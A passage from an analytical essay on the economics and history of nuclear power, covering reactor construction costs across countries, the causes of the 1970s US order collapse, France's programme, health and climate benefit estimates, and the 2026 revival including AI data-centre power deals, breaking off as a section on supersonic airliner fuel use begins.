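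Hinkley Point C, in the west of England, will have two EPRs, the same French reactor design as Flamanville 3. When EDF approved the project in 2016, it expected to spend £18 billion in 2015 prices and to start the first reactor in 2025. By 2024 its estimate had reached £31–34 billion, as Nuclear Engineering International reports. The latest estimate, in EDF's July 2026 accounts, is about £35 billion in 2015 prices, or about £11 per watt, with the first reactor due to start in 2030 and the second in 2031. In today's money the total is almost £49 billion, according to Digital Look's *EDF reports lower earnings after fresh Hinkley Point impairment*.

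EDF says another year's delay would add about £1 billion to the cost. That figure seems to leave out most of the cost of capital, since a return of only 5% on £30 billion would be £1.5 billion a year. EDF has paid for the project from its own funds since the end of 2023, so much of that cost takes the form of a poor return for EDF and its owner, the French state, and little of it is loan interest.

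Britain is now testing whether repeating a reactor design makes it cheaper to build. Sizewell C, on the east coast, will use a design that is 85% the same as Hinkley's. Its backers have paid Hinkley £1.6 billion for its expertise and for the benefits of going second, according to EDF's *2025 Management Report* (2026). The Public Accounts Committee's *Sizewell C* (2026), a report from the British parliament, gives an expected construction cost of £40.5–47.7 billion. That is slightly below Hinkley's current-money figure, though the two may not use the same price basis. The committee was sceptical even of this estimate, because no comparable nuclear station anywhere had been completed on time and on budget.

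### Whether costs have to rise

Some researchers argue from the American and British records that rising costs are inherent in the technology. Reactors are very large, builders assemble them on site, and each accident or near-accident gives engineers new hazards to design against, so experience might make a plant more complicated instead of cheaper. Others blame the way particular countries organised their industries. The best evidence on this question comes from countries that organised theirs differently.

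Construction costs rose even in France, where conditions should have helped contain them. The country had one utility, one reactor manufacturer and a centralised regulator, and it built its reactors in long standard series. In 2010 the energy economist Arnulf Grubler found that costs had risen substantially over the programme, which he called "a case of negative learning by doing". He had to infer the cost of each reactor from EDF's yearly spending. After France's national audit office published actual construction costs in 2012, Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque found a smaller increase and some learning among reactors of the same size and type.

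*Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) estimates that French costs still at least doubled between the 1960s and the 2000s. In Liu's talk *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*, French costs are fairly stable within each reactor model and jump when EDF moves to a new one. The later models were larger and more complex, partly because French engineers wanted to replace the original American design with their own. France's experience suggests that repeating a design can hold costs steady, but that a single national utility may still abandon a design that works.

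South Korea is the usual example of falling costs. In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. They found that costs rose much less outside the United States and fell in South Korea. They concluded that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

Critics objected that Lovering and her co-authors used overnight costs, which leave out interest and so miss much of the cost of delay, and that the Korean figures came from the industry and had not been independently checked. Eash-Gates and colleagues also note that independently verified costs are largely missing for China, Japan and South Korea. Liu thinks the Korean experience resembles the Chinese one but does not read Korean and could not validate the numbers. These figures are reasonable grounds for doubting that costs must always rise, but a poor basis for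 estimating how far costs can fall.

The Chinese evidence is newer and covers a much larger programme, with 58 reactors operating in 2024 and about ten new ones approved each year. Liu and colleagues found that China's construction costs had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed largely stable since. American costs rose about tenfold from the 1960s to the 2000s.

Chinese firms cut costs mainly by replacing imports. China bought its early reactors from France, Canada and Russia, and its own companies gradually took over the civil engineering, then the simpler components, and then critical parts such as reactor cores. Some Chinese-made tubes, cranes and pumps cost half as much as the imported versions. Chinese plants with a higher share of domestic content tend to cost less per watt, though costs seem to level off once that share passes 75%. A country can make this saving only once, and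 it was never available to the United States, which built its own reactors from the start.

Liu found little sign of learning in the usual sense. For one of the two main Chinese designs, experience had no statistically significant effect on cost. For the other, costs fell as more plants were built, but builders were also using more domestic parts and putting four or six reactors on one site, so the cause is unclear. Construction firms got faster at structural work as they gained experience, but installation firms got slower, perhaps because the equipment varied between models and became more complicated. The second reactor of a pair took about as long to build as the first.

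China also faced few pressures that pushed costs up. State-owned companies borrowed at 3 to 4%, regulation was stable, and steady orders kept suppliers and crews employed. Builders typically finished a reactor within six years, roughly twice as fast as French and American builders. That prevented much of the rework, idle labour and interest that made American plants so expensive. The newest Chinese designs, which the government adopted for greater safety after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, have pushed costs up again, just as costs jumped with each new model in France.

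The Chinese figures have weaknesses. Liu collected them from news reports, yearbooks, interviews and the environmental assessments that companies file before building. Those assessments can miss overruns, so Liu looked for final costs where possible. The Taishan plant ended up about 70% over its initial estimate. No outside auditor has checked the totals, and subsidies may be hidden in them. To get overnight costs, Liu removed interest at an assumed rate of 3.5%. If the true rate were 7%, the estimates would fall by only about a tenth, given a construction time of six years.

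Construction times provide a partial check on the cost claims because they are public and accurate. A country that regularly finishes reactors in six years is unlikely to be hiding cost increases on the American scale, so it seems believable that Chinese costs have been roughly stable. It is less certain that they halved, because that claim rests on a small number of early plants, and Liu has also described the sharp fall as taking place during the 2000s. Comparisons in dollars are even less reliable because they depend on exchange rates and the inflation adjustment used.

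These records suggest that large cost increases are avoidable. Costs have stayed fairly steady where the same companies kept building the same design under stable rules, and have risen when the design or the rules changed. But none of these countries has had the long, continuous decline in costs that made solar panels cheap. Much of China's success may also be hard to repeat elsewhere. According to Liu, one of its newer reactors costs about $2 per watt at home and about twice as much in Pakistan, the only country to which China has exported one. Liu sees competition from cheap renewables and storage as the main challenge for nuclear power, even within China.

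## How regulation and slower demand stopped reactor orders

American reactor costs rose over two decades, but orders collapsed within about a year. Utilities ordered 126 reactors between 1970 and 1974, net of cancellations, according to Invention & Technology. From 1975 to 1978 they ordered 13 and finished none, and then they ordered nothing for three decades. Some writers blame safety regulators, while others blame slower growth in demand, expensive borrowing and, later, cheap natural gas. Some of these causes came too late to explain the collapse.

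### New rules for plants already under construction

The first big legal change came in July 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission had done as little of this as it could. Its licensing boards ignored environmental questions unless somebody raised them, and it accepted other agencies' word that a plant met water-quality standards. A federal appeals court ruled that the Commission had to weigh the environmental costs and benefits of each plant itself, even if the plant was already under construction. Licensing nearly stopped for about a year and a half while the staff caught up, but buyers still placed record numbers of orders in 1972 and 1973.

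The licensing system also allowed the Commission to change its requirements during construction. The Commission issued a construction permit based on a preliminary design and reviewed the final design only before granting an operating licence. A change that its staff demanded late in construction could mean tearing out finished work.

The staff had good reasons for some of these demands. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because fission leaves behind radioactive atoms that keep decaying. This heat caused few problems in small reactors, but the core of a 1,000-megawatt reactor could melt unless emergency pumps kept water flowing through it. Utilities had ordered reactors of that size before anyone had run one. In 1971, calculations suggested that steam in an overheated core might keep the emergency water out. Invention & Technology reports that the Commission had only three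 people evaluating emergency cooling systems in 1969. The Commission later quadrupled its regulatory staff. Full tests, completed in 1978, showed that the cooling systems worked better than expected.

Accidents led to further rules. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks and started a fire that damaged about 1,600 cables, some of which controlled safety equipment. Regulators later required plants to keep the cables of back-up systems apart. One firm counted 145 new federal directives during the 1970s. The time needed to build a reactor rose from 5.5 years in 1967 to 8.5 years in 1974, while a coal plant still took about five.

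In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety regulation in January 1975, and another agency took over reactor development. Supporters of nuclear power have complained ever since that the NRC gets blamed for accidents but gets no credit for cheap electricity, so it is always safer for the agency to require more safety measures.

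The NRC soon adopted the rule that its critics dislike most, which is that radiation exposure must be "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. Dose limits set a maximum, and ALARA obliges operators to keep exposure as far below the maximum as is practical, as McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, explains. The principle rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small. At high doses the link is well established. Below a few hundred millirems (an average American receives about 300 a year from natural sources), it is much harder to tell whether radiation caused a given cancer, according to Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*

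### Demand growth after 1973

Utilities had planned for fast growth because demand had long grown fast. Demand for electricity rose by 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972, a rate that doubles it every ten years, and the price of electricity had fallen, after inflation, for two decades. Most utilities forecast demand by extending the past trend, without considering economic growth or prices. This account comes from *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's study for Congress, *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984).

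Electricity demand grew by only 2.6% a year from 1973 to 1982, because the oil crisis brought a recession and appeals to save energy, and because electricity prices rose about 4% a year faster than inflation between 1970 and 1982.

A moderate error in forecasting demand leads to a large error in the number of plants needed. Suppose a utility had a peak demand of 10,000 megawatts in 1973 and kept a reserve of 21% above that, the national average at the time. The table shows what it would need by 1982, ignoring the replacement of old plants.

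| Megawatts | Growth of 7.1% a year | Growth of 2.6% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Peak demand in 1982 | 18,500 | 12,600 |
| Capacity needed, with 21% reserve | 22,400 | 15,200 |
| New capacity to build from 1973 | 10,300 | 3,100 |

Demand in 1982 is 32% lower than forecast, but the utility needs 70% less new capacity. Because a reactor took eight years or more to go from contract to operation, many utilities had plants half built when they learned they needed less capacity. The national reserve margin rose from 21% to about 37% before it began to fall.

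Utilities were also running short of money. They paid for new plants mostly by borrowing and selling shares, and inflation made both more expensive. In the early 1970s almost 80% of utilities had one of the top two credit ratings. By 1981 fewer than a quarter did, and the average utility's shares sold for 70% of the value of the assets behind them. Selling new shares at that price hurts existing owners. If a company has 100 shares, each backed by $100 of assets, and sells 50 more at $70, each share is then backed by $90 of assets.

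By the end of September 1974, utilities had deferred 70 reactors already on order and cancelled nine. The nuclear consultant Will Davis cites these figures in *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* (2019), from the Atomic Energy Commission's last annual review of the industry. The Commission attributed the deferrals to the unexpected drop in demand and the difficulty of raising capital. It wrote that reactors were affected most because they cost so much and took so long to build.

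Few people realised that the slowdown in demand was permanent. In May 1979, the audit office of Congress found that forecasters still expected electricity demand to grow by about 4.5% a year until 1990 (GAO, 1979). It warned of serious shortages in the 1980s if the country stopped building reactors.

### Three Mile Island, interest rates and gas

The accident at Three Mile Island began on 28 March 1979, four and a half years after the wave of deferrals. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought the valve was closed because the control-room indicator showed only that it had received a command to close. They shut down emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. Nobody was injured, but about 140,000 people left the area.

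After the Three Mile Island accident, President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, which concluded that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. The NRC responded with many new directives. By 1980 the projected time to build a reactor had reached 12 years, Invention & Technology reports, and the cost of labour and equipment more than doubled between 1979 and 1983. Orders had nearly ceased before the accident, so it could not have stopped them, but it made the reactors still under construction much more expensive.

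Interest rates peaked at the same time. In 1980 the prime rate, which banks charge their best customers, passed 21%. High inflation made the real cost of borrowing much lower, but many utilities had to pay the interest years before regulators let them charge customers for the plant. Those conditions were especially hard on projects with 12-year schedules. By 1984 utilities had cancelled about 110 of the 246 gigawatts of nuclear capacity they had ordered.

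Gas was not yet a competitor because a 1978 law restricted its use in power stations, and the GAO assumed that utilities would burn none by 2000. Congress repealed the restrictions in 1987. By the 1990s, when utilities needed new capacity again, they could buy gas plants that used the hot exhaust of one turbine to make steam for another. These plants were efficient, cost far less than a reactor and took two or three years to build. After 2008, shale drilling made the fuel cheap as well. The average American price fell from almost $9 per million British thermal units in 2008 to less than $3 in 2012.

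The fall in gas prices undermined an attempted revival of reactor building. Between 2007 and 2009, companies applied to build 28 reactors under a newer system in which the NRC approves construction and operation together, before work starts. The NRC eventually licensed 14. The owners began building only four of these, the pairs at Vogtle and V.C. Summer, and decided not to build the other ten.

### The case that regulation was the main cause

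Bernard Cohen, a physicist at the University of Pittsburgh, made the most detailed argument against the regulators in his 1990 book *The Nuclear Energy Option*. He called the growth in requirements "regulatory ratcheting", because they could tighten but almost never loosened. Between the early and late 1970s, he reported, new requirements increased the steel in a plant of a given output by 41%, concrete by 27%, piping by 50% and electrical cable by 36%. He estimated that ratcheting had quadrupled the cost of a plant, beyond the effect of inflation.

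The quantities of material are Cohen's best evidence, because they don't depend on wages, interest or general inflation. But increases of 27 to 50% account for only a small part of his fourfold rise in cost. The rest must come from extra labour, engineering and delay, where it is much harder to separate the effects of the regulator's demands from those of poor management.

Jack Devanney, an engineer who wrote the book *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop*, puts more weight on incentives. Utilities in the late 1960s thought reactors could compete with very cheap coal, and the physics has not changed since. Devanney blames the linear no-threshold model and ALARA, the rule that radiation exposure must be "as low as reasonably achievable". Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, explains the argument in an essay on the book. If a regulator considers any safety measure reasonable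 as long as nuclear power remains affordable, then whenever reactors become cheaper than coal, safety requirements will grow until the advantage has gone. On this view, nuclear power can never be much cheaper than its rivals, whatever engineers invent.

This would explain why good engineering so rarely led to lower costs, but it describes the written rule less well. In 1975 the NRC decided that equipment to reduce the radiation in a plant's routine releases was worth adding if it cost less than $1,000 for each person-rem avoided (one person-rem is a dose of one rem to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people). A $500,000 filter that avoided 100 person-rems would fail this test, at $5,000 per person-rem, however profitable the plant was. Most of the expensive changes of the 1970s also came from efforts to prevent accidents, such as a loss of cooling water, rather than from ALARA.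 Devanney's point about incentives may still apply to those changes, because the law let regulators pursue safety without regard to cost.

The late-1960s prices are also weaker evidence than they look. Manufacturers lost money on the fixed-price plants, and the cheap reactors had less protection against fires and loss of cooling than engineers later thought necessary.

### Replies from the dates and the cost data

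Davis argues from reactor orders that the American nuclear boom ended in 1974, before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The timing is also evidence against slow licensing as the cause. In 1974, utilities deferred half their projects even though the Atomic Energy Commission had cut its review time for construction permits to 19 months and issued 13 operating licences in ten months.

Regulation had already made reactors expensive and slow to build, which is partly why utilities short of money deferred them first. But utilities cancelled coal plants as well, and the 1984 study found that the cost of a coal plant had roughly tripled, after inflation, between plants completed in 1971 and those due in the 1980s. The cost of a nuclear plant rose more than fivefold. If whatever tripled the cost of coal plants did the same to reactors, causes specific to nuclear power raised reactor costs by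 a further factor of about 1.7. Regulation probably explains much of that further increase. It also explains some of the increase for coal, because new rules required many plants to remove sulphur from their smoke.

In 2007 the energy researchers Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman published the cost of electricity from 99 American reactors, including construction, fuel and operation. Construction costs were already rising among reactors completed before 1979, so the response to the Three Mile Island accident that year can't have started the increase. Regulation may still have contributed, because regulators' demands had been growing since about 1971.

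The cost differences between reactors are a bigger problem for the regulation thesis. Koomey and Hultman found that the most expensive reactors produced electricity at several times the cost of the cheapest. The Office of Technology Assessment found severalfold differences in construction cost even between plants built in the same year, and noted that several utilities had kept to their budgets and schedules under the existing rules. National rules can't easily explain such gaps, as the comparison of median and low-cost plants from 1987 also suggested. The gaps probably arose because frequent rule changes did the most damage where managers were least able to cope with them.

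### Dividing the blame

Slower demand and scarce capital best explain why orders stopped in 1974. Regulation explains much of why reactors had become so expensive, and therefore why utilities cancelled more than twice as many nuclear units as coal units between 1972 and 1983. Three Mile Island drove up the cost of the remaining plants, and cheap gas later removed most of the reason to order new ones. No single rule closed the market to reactors the way the ban on supersonic flight over land closed routes to Concorde.

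Assigning each cause a percentage of the increase is harder, because their effects multiply. Suppose new rules double the cost of a plant and higher interest raises it by another 50%, so that a $1 billion plant costs $3 billion. Without the new rules it would have cost $1.5 billion, so they seem responsible for $1.5 billion of the $2 billion increase. Without the higher interest it would have cost $2 billion, so interest seems responsible for $1 billion. The two shares add up to 125% of the increase, and any way of reducing them to 100% is arbitrary. The MIT estimate that direct interference from safety measures caused about 30% of the rise in containment costs depends on such choices.

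After 1974, many utilities did not need new plants and could get power more cheaply from coal. Either condition was ordinarily enough to stop a utility from ordering a reactor, so removing only one would have changed little.

The effect of lighter regulation is also uncertain because some of the rules prevented accidents. Reactors would have been cheaper, but nobody knows how many more accidents like Three Mile Island there would have been. That accident destroyed a nearly new reactor, and another like it might have cost the industry more than the rules did.

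### The American attempt to loosen the rules

The United States is now testing the claim that regulation stopped reactor orders. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to overhaul its rules by the end of 2026 and made it government policy to quadruple the country's reactor fleet by 2050. The NRC has since begun several dozen rule changes (Martucci, 2026, *A ‘wholesale revision’ of US nuclear rules is on the table*). One licensing proposal runs to 553 pages, and *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes it as perhaps the most consequential in a generation. By early September the agency had nearly finished proposing changes, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, but it had yet to make most of them final.

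The first major reactor rule to become final under the order came in October 2026. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, it lets companies support a licence application with test data from reactors that the Energy Department or the military has authorised. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that applicants must still meet the same safety requirements and identify any differences between the test reactor and the commercial one.

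Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) describes a second rule, which speeds up the hearings at which opponents can challenge a licence. These hearings often took years. They will now start while NRC staff are still reviewing the application, and the agency aims to finish most within about a year. In November it also limited its independent committee of safety experts to new designs and other significant safety questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

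In July 2026 the NRC proposed abolishing ALARA, the change closest to Devanney's argument. The proposal was still not final at the end of September. It would keep the dose limits the same and have operators follow a list of precautions that get stricter as doses approach those limits. The Energy Department has already dropped ALARA. Critics fear that doses will rise towards the limits. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that he expected no major changes at existing large reactors, though companies designing smaller ones might move faster with clearer requirements. If he is right, ALARA is not a major reason today's plants are expensive to run.

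Construction costs would be better evidence for the regulation thesis than more orders, because demand from data centres and government support are also rising. If regulation was the main cause of the increase in costs, reactors begun under the new rules should have a much lower overnight cost than Vogtle, with most of the saving in engineering, supervision and rework. Faster licensing with unchanged building costs would count against the thesis, as it did in 1974. Martucci reports that experts expect few if any new American reactors to start up before 2030, so the final costs of plants built under the new rules will not be known for years.

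## What nuclear power did change

Nuclear power fell far short of the forecasts, but for decades it supplied a large part of the world's electricity. Its share peaked at 17.5% in 1996 and was 8.8% in 2025, according to the annual World Nuclear Industry Status Report. The anti-nuclear campaigner Green (2026) cites both figures as evidence of stagnation in *Nuclear power’s quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight*. The industry's own figures, in the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026 Full Document* (2026), are almost the same, at around 17% for the mid-1990s and 9% for 2025. The share fell because total electricity supply grew faster than nuclear output, which reached a record of about 2,700 terawatt-hours in 2025 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours).

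Nuclear power's share of electricity varies widely by country. In 2025 reactors produced 373 of mainland France's 547.5 terawatt-hours, or 68%. The American share is about 18%, according to Oort Cloud Report's *The Nuclear Renaissance* (2026). China's reactors generated more than France's in 2025, at 485 terawatt-hours, but this was only 4.6% of the country's electricity, according to *在建规模全球第一* (2026) from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

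### How France replaced its power stations

In 1973 France got about 8% of its electricity from reactors and roughly 40% from oil, nearly all of it imported. In March 1974, after that winter's oil shock, Pierre Messmer's government decided without a vote in parliament to rely on nuclear power for almost all new generating capacity. EDF was to start building 13 large reactors within two years. Planners projected 80 reactors by 1985 and 170 by 2000.

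France had fewer than 60 reactors in 2000, about a third of the number planned. Even the most successful nuclear programme was therefore overhyped, judged by the ratio of actual to forecast use. It still changed the country's electricity supply very quickly. The nuclear share reached about a quarter in 1980, 65% in 1985 and 75% in 1990, while the fossil fuel share fell from about two-thirds to about a tenth.

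Most other countries had less reason than France to turn to nuclear power, or less ability to do so. France had little oil or gas, and its coal was expensive to mine. The United States and West Germany had plenty of coal, and Britain also had oil and gas under the North Sea. EDF, the French state utility, could borrow with the backing of the state, while American utilities had to persuade investors and state regulators one plant at a time. Voters stopped some programmes. Austrians voted in 1978 not to open a completed reactor, and Italy closed its last reactors by 1990, after a referendum.

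Like American utilities, EDF overestimated demand. But it kept building, and by the late 1980s it had more capacity than France needed. It sold the surplus electricity abroad and encouraged households to use electric heating. Much of the difference between France and the United States may therefore be that EDF was better able to withstand overestimating demand than American utilities were.

Sweden built reactors even faster for its size. Staffan Qvist and Barry Brook extrapolated from the Swedish record in their 2015 paper, *Potential for Worldwide Displacement of Fossil-Fuel Electricity by Nuclear Energy*, and concluded that reactors could replace most of the world's fossil-fuel electricity in about three decades. This is good evidence of how fast builders can work, but it is little help in judging whether governments, lenders and voters elsewhere would want the plants, and their reluctance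 was the obstacle in most countries.

### Whether a new source of electricity is a transformation

The French programme transformed the electricity industry but had no obvious effect of that size on the wider economy or on daily life. French homes and factories used the same current as before. Income per person did not grow markedly faster than in neighbouring countries, and people in Italy, without any reactors, lived much as people in France did. Countries differ in many other ways, so this comparison could miss a modest benefit, but probably not a transformation.

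Some effects reached beyond the industry. France became less exposed to the price of oil, and its carbon dioxide emissions fell by about a fifth during the 1980s while its economy grew. Electric heating became more common there than in most of Europe. Relying on one technology also brought a new risk. In 2022 EDF had to shut down a dozen reactors to inspect their pipes for the same kind of cracking.

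It is fair to say that nuclear power did not transform output or daily life, even in France. But that understates the reactors' value, because cleaner air and a more stable climate hardly show up in output or daily life.

### Submarines

Reactors made the most difference at sea, where they had no close substitute. A diesel submarine needs air to run its engines, so under water it relies on batteries, which in the 1950s lasted a day or two at walking pace and about an hour at full speed. A reactor needs no air. The first nuclear submarine, the American *Nautilus*, put to sea in January 1955, and five years later the *Triton* went around the world under water in about two months. Food now limits the length of a patrol more than fuel does. Modern diesel submarines with fuel cells or similar equipment can stay down for two or three weeks, but only at low speed.

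Nuclear power made much less difference to surface ships, which can burn oil. The US Navy kept reactors in its large aircraft carriers but retired all nine of its nuclear cruisers in the 1990s, largely because they were expensive to run. The American nuclear cargo ship *Savannah* sailed for about a decade but could not compete with oil-fired ships. Russia still runs nuclear icebreakers, which work for long periods in places where refuelling is difficult.

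The social-saving formula does not work for submarines, because no amount of spending on 1950s diesel engines would have made a two-month underwater voyage possible. Nuclear propulsion changed naval warfare while adding almost nothing to national output. It also shaped the civilian industry, since most power reactors today are pressurised-water reactors, the type the US Navy developed for *Nautilus*.

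### Deaths and emissions avoided

The best-known estimate of nuclear power's benefits to health and climate comes from *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, by the climate scientists Kharecha and Hansen (2013). They calculated that between 1971 and 2009 nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths, mostly from air pollution, and greenhouse gas emissions equivalent to 64 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 8% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels over that period.

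They assumed that fossil fuels would otherwise have generated all of each country's nuclear electricity. In their calculation, coal replaced reactors that produced more than 65% of their maximum output and gas replaced the rest, so coal made up about 95% of the replacement worldwide. They then multiplied this electricity by the deaths and emissions that each fuel causes per unit, and subtracted those caused by nuclear power.

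| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Tonnes of CO₂-equivalent per gigawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 28.7 (range 7.2–114) | 1,045 |
| Natural gas | 2.8 (range 0.7–11.2) | 602 |
| Nuclear | 0.07 | 65 |

The death rates come from European data, except for coal in China, where Kharecha and Hansen used 77 deaths per terawatt-hour. Because the rates have wide ranges, the results do too. For 2000–2009, they estimated that nuclear power prevented 76,000 deaths a year, with a range of 19,000 to 300,000.

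They estimated that nuclear power caused 4,900 deaths and thought this figure too high, because the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation could conclusively attribute only 43 deaths to the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Other researchers, who assume that even tiny doses cause some cancers, have projected tens of thousands of deaths. But 50,000 deaths would still be less than 3% of the number avoided, so this dispute hardly affects the result.

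The main weakness of the estimate of deaths prevented is its assumption about what would have replaced the reactors. If half the replacement power had come from gas, the estimate would fall by more than 40%. It would fall further if people had used less electricity, as some French households would have done without EDF's surplus. Kharecha and Hansen reply that efficient gas plants became available only in the early 1990s, after utilities had built most of the reactors, and that coal plants were closest to reactors in size and running hours. Their argument is convincing for the 1970s and 1980s, when American utilities that gave up on reactors mostly burned coal, but less so for later years, as gas and then wind and solar became serious alternatives.

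Benjamin Sovacool and others criticised the study soon after it appeared. In their *Response to comment on "Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions"* (2013), Kharecha and Hansen denied that they had presented nuclear power as the only major option for replacing fossil fuels, or had picked the worst estimates for coal. The estimated climate benefit depends heavily on which fuel nuclear power is compared with. The World Nuclear Association estimates that reactors have avoided 97 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide since 1970 compared with coal, but only 44 billion compared with gas.

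### A social saving for France

The same death and emission rates allow a rough calculation of nuclear power's social saving. In 2019 French reactors generated 379.5 terawatt-hours. Suppose that nuclear electricity cost 5 cents (of a euro) per kilowatt-hour and that coal plants would have supplied it for 5.5. These are round numbers chosen for illustration, and the true cost of French nuclear power is disputed. At market prices:

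social saving = €0.005 × 379.5 billion = €1.9 billion

That saving is 0.08% of France's GDP of about €2.4 trillion. If nuclear power cost 6 cents, it would be an extra cost of €1.9 billion instead. By this measure, the reactors that supplied most of the country's electricity made almost no economic difference.

Pollution adds to the cost of coal. Over the year, coal would have caused about 10,900 more deaths than nuclear power, or 28.6 more per terawatt-hour, and 372 million more tonnes of emissions. The table uses a value of €3 million for each death avoided, close to the figure French officials use to assess public projects, and €50 for each tonne. Its figures for gas are based on the assumption that gas power would also have cost 5.5 cents.

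| Billions of euros, 2019 | Market saving | Deaths avoided | Emissions avoided | Total | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against coal, ignoring pollution | 1.9 | – | – | 1.9 | 0.08% |
| Against coal, pricing pollution | 1.9 | 32.6 | 18.6 | 53.1 | 2.2% |
| Against gas, pricing pollution | 1.9 | 3.1 | 10.2 | 15.2 | 0.6% |

Including the cost of pollution makes the saving 28 times as large, close to 2.7% of output, one of Fogel's lower figures for the American railroads. The death rate for coal is so uncertain that the estimate in the second row could range from 1.2% to about 6%. That estimate is probably too high for 2019, since modern filters had made European coal plants cleaner by then. Compared with wind or solar power, the gain from avoided pollution would almost disappear, and any remaining saving would depend on the cost of supplying electricity when the weather was unfavourable.

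A skeptic who calls nuclear power economically marginal and an advocate who calls it one of the most valuable technologies of the century could agree on every physical fact. They disagree about what the reactors replaced and whether to count harm that nobody paid for.

### The revival in late 2026

Governments again have large plans for nuclear power. At the 2023 climate conference in Dubai, more than 20 countries pledged to triple the world's nuclear capacity between 2020 and 2050, and 38 have now endorsed the goal. The World Nuclear Association calculates that national targets would bring capacity to 1,457 gigawatts in 2050. But 559 gigawatts of that, or 38%, has no identified project, and the total also relies on many existing reactors running for up to 80 years. To reach that total, builders would have to start reactors at about six times the current rate by the mid-2030s. In *The state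 of nuclear power in 2026*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) counted only one final investment decision from the pledge by June, for Sizewell C.

Reactor construction is increasing, though mostly in a few countries. Green reports that 73 reactors were under construction in July 2026, the most since 1987, and that 37 of them were in China. According to the International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026*, 94% of the reactors begun in the past decade were of Chinese or Russian design. New reactors added 3 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, and closures removed the same amount. Solar power generated more electricity than nuclear power that year.

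Restarting an old reactor is quicker than building a new one. Japan has been restarting reactors it shut down after the Fukushima accident, and these deliver electricity, though Green counts 18 still in long-term outage. In the United States, Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* gives the combined capacity of three planned restarts as 2.25 gigawatts, with backing from Microsoft and Google. The headline is premature, because the plant due to restart first, Palisades in Michigan, had not begun a chain reaction by 30 November, although it had all its fuel on board (World Nuclear News, *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart*, 2026). The energy secretary had said in October that Palisades, which closed in 2022, might restart by the end of November (Carmody and Smith, *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away*,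 2026).

AI companies want steady power for their data centres and can pay well for it. Some of their contracts support new capacity, while others buy electricity from existing plants. In October 2026 Google agreed to buy power from Constellation, which owns the largest American reactor fleet, and Oracle agreed to buy power from the existing Point Beach plant in Wisconsin, according to World Nuclear News's *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026). Constellation will spend $4.3 billion on equipment to get more electricity from its existing reactors, but the deal includes no new reactors, according to Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates*. The upgrades cost about $4.80 per watt, roughly a third of Vogtle's cost per watt. The first extra power is due in 2028 and the last by the end of 2032, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Constellation's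 $4.3B uprate deal shows the real AI power is an old reactor* (2026).

Amazon is backing Cascade, a new plant in Washington state that would use up to 12 small reactors. Voltgrid News' *Energy Northwest Cascade SMR* (2026) reports that the NRC had not received an application for a construction permit by 30 November.

| American project | AI company | Capacity (megawatts) | Position at the end of November 2026 |
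|---|---|---|---|
| Three restarts | Microsoft and Google, for two of them | 2,250 | None generating |
| Upgrades to 11 reactors | Google | 890 | First extra power due in 2028 |
| Cascade | Amazon | 320, with an option on 960 | No permit application |
| Point Beach | Oracle | No new capacity | Already generating |

None of the new capacity in the table was delivering electricity at the end of November. If all of it comes online, including Amazon's full option, it will add about 4.1 gigawatts to the American reactor fleet, an increase of about 4%, and supply less than 1% of the country's electricity.

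## The fuel and noise limits of supersonic airliners

Fuel was a small part of the cost of nuclear electricity but a large part of the cost of supersonic flight. Concorde flew from London to New York in about three and a half hours, according to Fly Away Simulation. It burned about as much fuel on the trip as a Boeing 747, which had more than three times as many seats. Its sonic boom also kept it from flying at full speed over most land.

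### Why flight at twice the speed of sound takes more fuel

When an aircraft cruises at a steady height and speed, the lift from its wings equals its weight, and the thrust of its engines equals the drag. The thrust it needs is therefore its weight divided by its ratio of lift to drag. An aircraft weighing 170 tonnes with a ratio of 17 needs thrust equal to the weight of 10 tonnes. With a ratio of 7, it needs thrust equal to the weight of about 24 tonnes.

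The energy needed to fly one kilometre is the drag multiplied by the distance, so speed affects it only by changing the drag. A supersonic aircraft with the same weight, lift-to-drag ratio and engine efficiency as a slower one would use no more fuel per kilometre. But Concorde's lift-to-drag ratio was about 7 at twice the speed of sound (Mach 2), while an early 747's was about 17 at Mach 0.85.

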